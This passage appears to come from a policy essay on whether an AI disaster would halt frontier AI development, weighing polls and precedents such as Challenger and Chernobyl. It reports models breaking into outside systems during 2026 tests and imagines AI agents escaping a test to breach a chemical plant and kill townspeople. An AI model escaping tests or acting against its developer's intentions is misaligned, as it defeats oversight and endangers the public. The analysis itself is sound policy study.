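The US government could treat an AI developer the way California treated Cruise, since the Pentagon has agreements with eight suppliers. This would work only if people saw the fault as specific to that company, as they could with Cruise because Waymo had separate software and its own safety record. But in 2026 the models of four leading AI companies broke into outside systems during tests, so officials could not simply assume that another developer's models were safe. They would also need a way to single out one developer. California could suspend Cruise's permits because it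 had issued them, but no federal agency licenses frontier models.

### The polls and the midterm elections

Frontier AI would enter a disaster with much less goodwill than the shuttle had. About four in five Americans wanted the shuttle to continue even after its crews had died. In a late-September Associated Press-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, 64 percent said AI was developing too quickly, with 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans holding that view (summarized in Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86 percent supported requiring independent safety standards even if these slowed development.

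Most people still don't want to give the technology up. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 47 percent wanted companies to slow down their development of powerful systems, and 30 percent wanted them to stop, but only until the systems' safety "can be evaluated".

The government's main argument for speed, competition with China, has not persuaded the public. Fox News found in December 2025 that eight in ten voters preferred careful development, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries such as China. In the AP-NORC poll, just under half thought competing with China should be a high priority for AI policy, compared with about eight in ten for keeping AI under human control. Even support for military use is doubtful, since YouGov (2026) found in March that more Americans favored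 limits on the military's use of AI tools than opposed them.

It is less clear that accidents change these opinions. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, even though the break-ins had become public in between. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023, then barely moved through June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). An accident that kills people would be much more alarming than a break-in, though.

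Worry about AI has also become more partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals after 2023, while it went from 45 to 44 percent among conservatives. In another poll, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. A disaster might bring the parties together, but people might also adopt their party leaders' interpretation of it, as many Americans did with deaths in the Iraq war.

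The Democrats' victory in the midterms therefore matters, but voters did not give them a mandate to stop AI. The newsletter Transformer judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, although the industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well. Labow reports that before the election, 39 percent of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, and the two parties were almost level among the rest. Legislators have some evidence that they can oppose the industry and win, but much less evidence that voters will punish them for doing nothing.

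### Would a disaster work as a warning?

In August 2026, some researchers who favor a halt proposed a framework for identifying which disasters could cause one. Under it, a useful warning shot has to be likely, early enough to act on, visceral, sudden and unexpected. People must also blame AI for the harm and turn against its development, and a workable policy must be ready.

The disasters usually expected to halt frontier AI development may not do so. People might never learn that AI had helped cause a pandemic, just as scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19. A terrorist could also spread the work across several models and accounts, so that no company had a full record. An attack on power or water supplies might be easier to trace, but people could get used to a series of smaller attacks, and governments might respond by buying AI defenses.

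The Challenger accident met most of these conditions. It was sudden, shocking and plainly caused by the shuttle, but the public didn't turn against the program. This is a weakness in the framework, because hostility to a technology is very close to the outcome it is supposed to predict. The framework also counts only action strong enough to reduce the risk of extinction as a success, so a disaster that led to useful safety rules could still be a failure. The requirement for a ready policy has better support, since after Columbia and Thule, officials carried out changes that others had already planned or argued for.

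Another argument is that past accidents are the wrong comparison, because a shuttle crash never threatened the president's life, while a sufficiently powerful AI could kill everyone, including the people who make the decisions. If politicians understood this, they would treat AI like an approaching war and act before any disaster. Supporters point out that governments recognized the danger of nuclear weapons before anyone had exploded one.

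Nuclear weapons are weak evidence that leaders will stop developing a technology once they recognize its dangers. American and Soviet leaders both said after the Second World War that they wanted disarmament, then built tens of thousands of weapons because neither trusted the other. Leaders can understand that a technology might kill them and still think it more dangerous to stop alone. The heads of some AI companies are better evidence, because they have called for a slowdown even though they profit from the technology, but so far they have not persuaded Trump.

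An international agreement would make frontier AI development easier to stop. A comparison of past crises, including Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19, found five conditions that help bring one about: a capable institution, clear blame, harm across borders, compatible political interests and an available solution. After Chernobyl spread radiation over Europe in 1986, the International Atomic Energy Agency helped governments agree on two treaties within five months. In 1987, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, after the manufacturer DuPont had developed profitable substitutes. AI has no institution comparable to the atomic energy agency, and the United States and China each fear that the other would gain from a slowdown.

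Even Chernobyl did not stop nuclear power in the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union restarted two of the plant's three remaining reactors before the end of 1986, and the plant's last working reactor ran until 2000. The treaties that followed the accident required countries to report accidents and arranged for them to help one another, but did not close any reactors.

CNAS's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025) describes the opposite risk, that a public backlash could stall American AI and let China pull ahead. The full article, in Just Security, cites a statistical analysis that linked Three Mile Island to a 72 percent decline in reactor construction worldwide. But American reactor orders had nearly stopped before the accident, so at least part of the decline had already begun.

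Germany better supports the article's case. It shut all 17 of its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, although the last ones ran until 2023. Germany had other sources of electricity, a long-standing antinuclear movement and no nuclear navy to maintain. A country that bought its AI from abroad and did not regard it as vital might react similarly. The American government is less likely to do so as long as it expects China to continue. CNAS worries about a long stop because the United States could fall behind, but the same fear would give the government a reason to resume quickly.

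### Two hypothetical disasters

The table gives rough judgments of what would happen within two years of each of two hypothetical disasters. In the first, a model running an automated chemistry laboratory produces a toxic gas that kills 30 of its developer's employees. In the second, a company's AI agents escape from a test, break into the controls of a chemical plant and release a gas that kills 300 people in a nearby town. In both cases, investigators eventually find good evidence that the AI acted against its developer's intentions. The outcomes in the table can overlap.

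| Outcome | 30 laboratory employees die | 300 townspeople die |
|---|---|---|
| The company closes or is sold | Possible, especially if leading researchers died | Likely |
| Licensing of frontier models | Unlikely | About even odds |
| Government takeover of frontier development | Very unlikely | Perhaps one chance in ten |
| Pause in training new models | Likely at that company, for weeks or months | Likely at most American developers, for months |
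| Halt to frontier development | Almost no chance | Less than one chance in ten |

A fatal accident in an AI company's automated laboratory would resemble the SL-1 reactor explosion, after which the Army abandoned one reactor design and kept running others. The employees would have chosen to work there, though not necessarily to take that risk. Regulators could respond with rules for automated laboratories without deciding anything about AI in general. If the dead included the company's best researchers, it might not recover, just as the British airship program did not recover after the R101 crash killed its leading experts, but the company's competitors would carry on.

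The cause of the disaster in the town would be unclear at first. The plant's owner might suspect a broken valve, and officials might suspect foreign hackers, a suspicion that would initially strengthen the case for more AI. Once the AI company realized that its own agents were responsible, it would almost certainly stop training. Other developers would probably stop too, under pressure from the White House or their own employees. The company would face lawsuits and might not be able to pay the damages, but the government could still let a competitor take over the company's staff and models.

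Licensing would have strong public support, but Congress would first have to create a regulator or give an existing agency new powers. The pause might well end before the law took effect. The most likely lasting change would be to limit the most capable models to approved customers and the armed forces. Similarly, the shuttle stopped carrying commercial satellites, while NASA and the Pentagon kept using it.

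Officials might also conclude that private companies should not control systems this dangerous. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favors an international halt but also describes a "US National Project" in which the government races to build advanced AI. It argues that light regulation won't last, because governments will get more involved as AI becomes more important to their power. A government takeover could speed up AI development even though it would end the companies' independence.

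A halt would be difficult even if Washington wanted one. The institute's researchers propose an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development on demand and check that other countries have stopped. No such system exists, whereas NASA could ground the shuttle with one decision. The United States could order its own companies to stop, but it would then have to decide every few months whether to trust that China was not pulling ahead.

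A halt would be more likely if investigators found the same dangerous fault in the models used by the military, because replacing the supplier would no longer help. It would be more likely still if China had a similar disaster. A second disaster after companies had made repairs and resumed training might matter most, since armed bomber flights and the Navy's rigid airships both continued after one serious accident but ended after the next.
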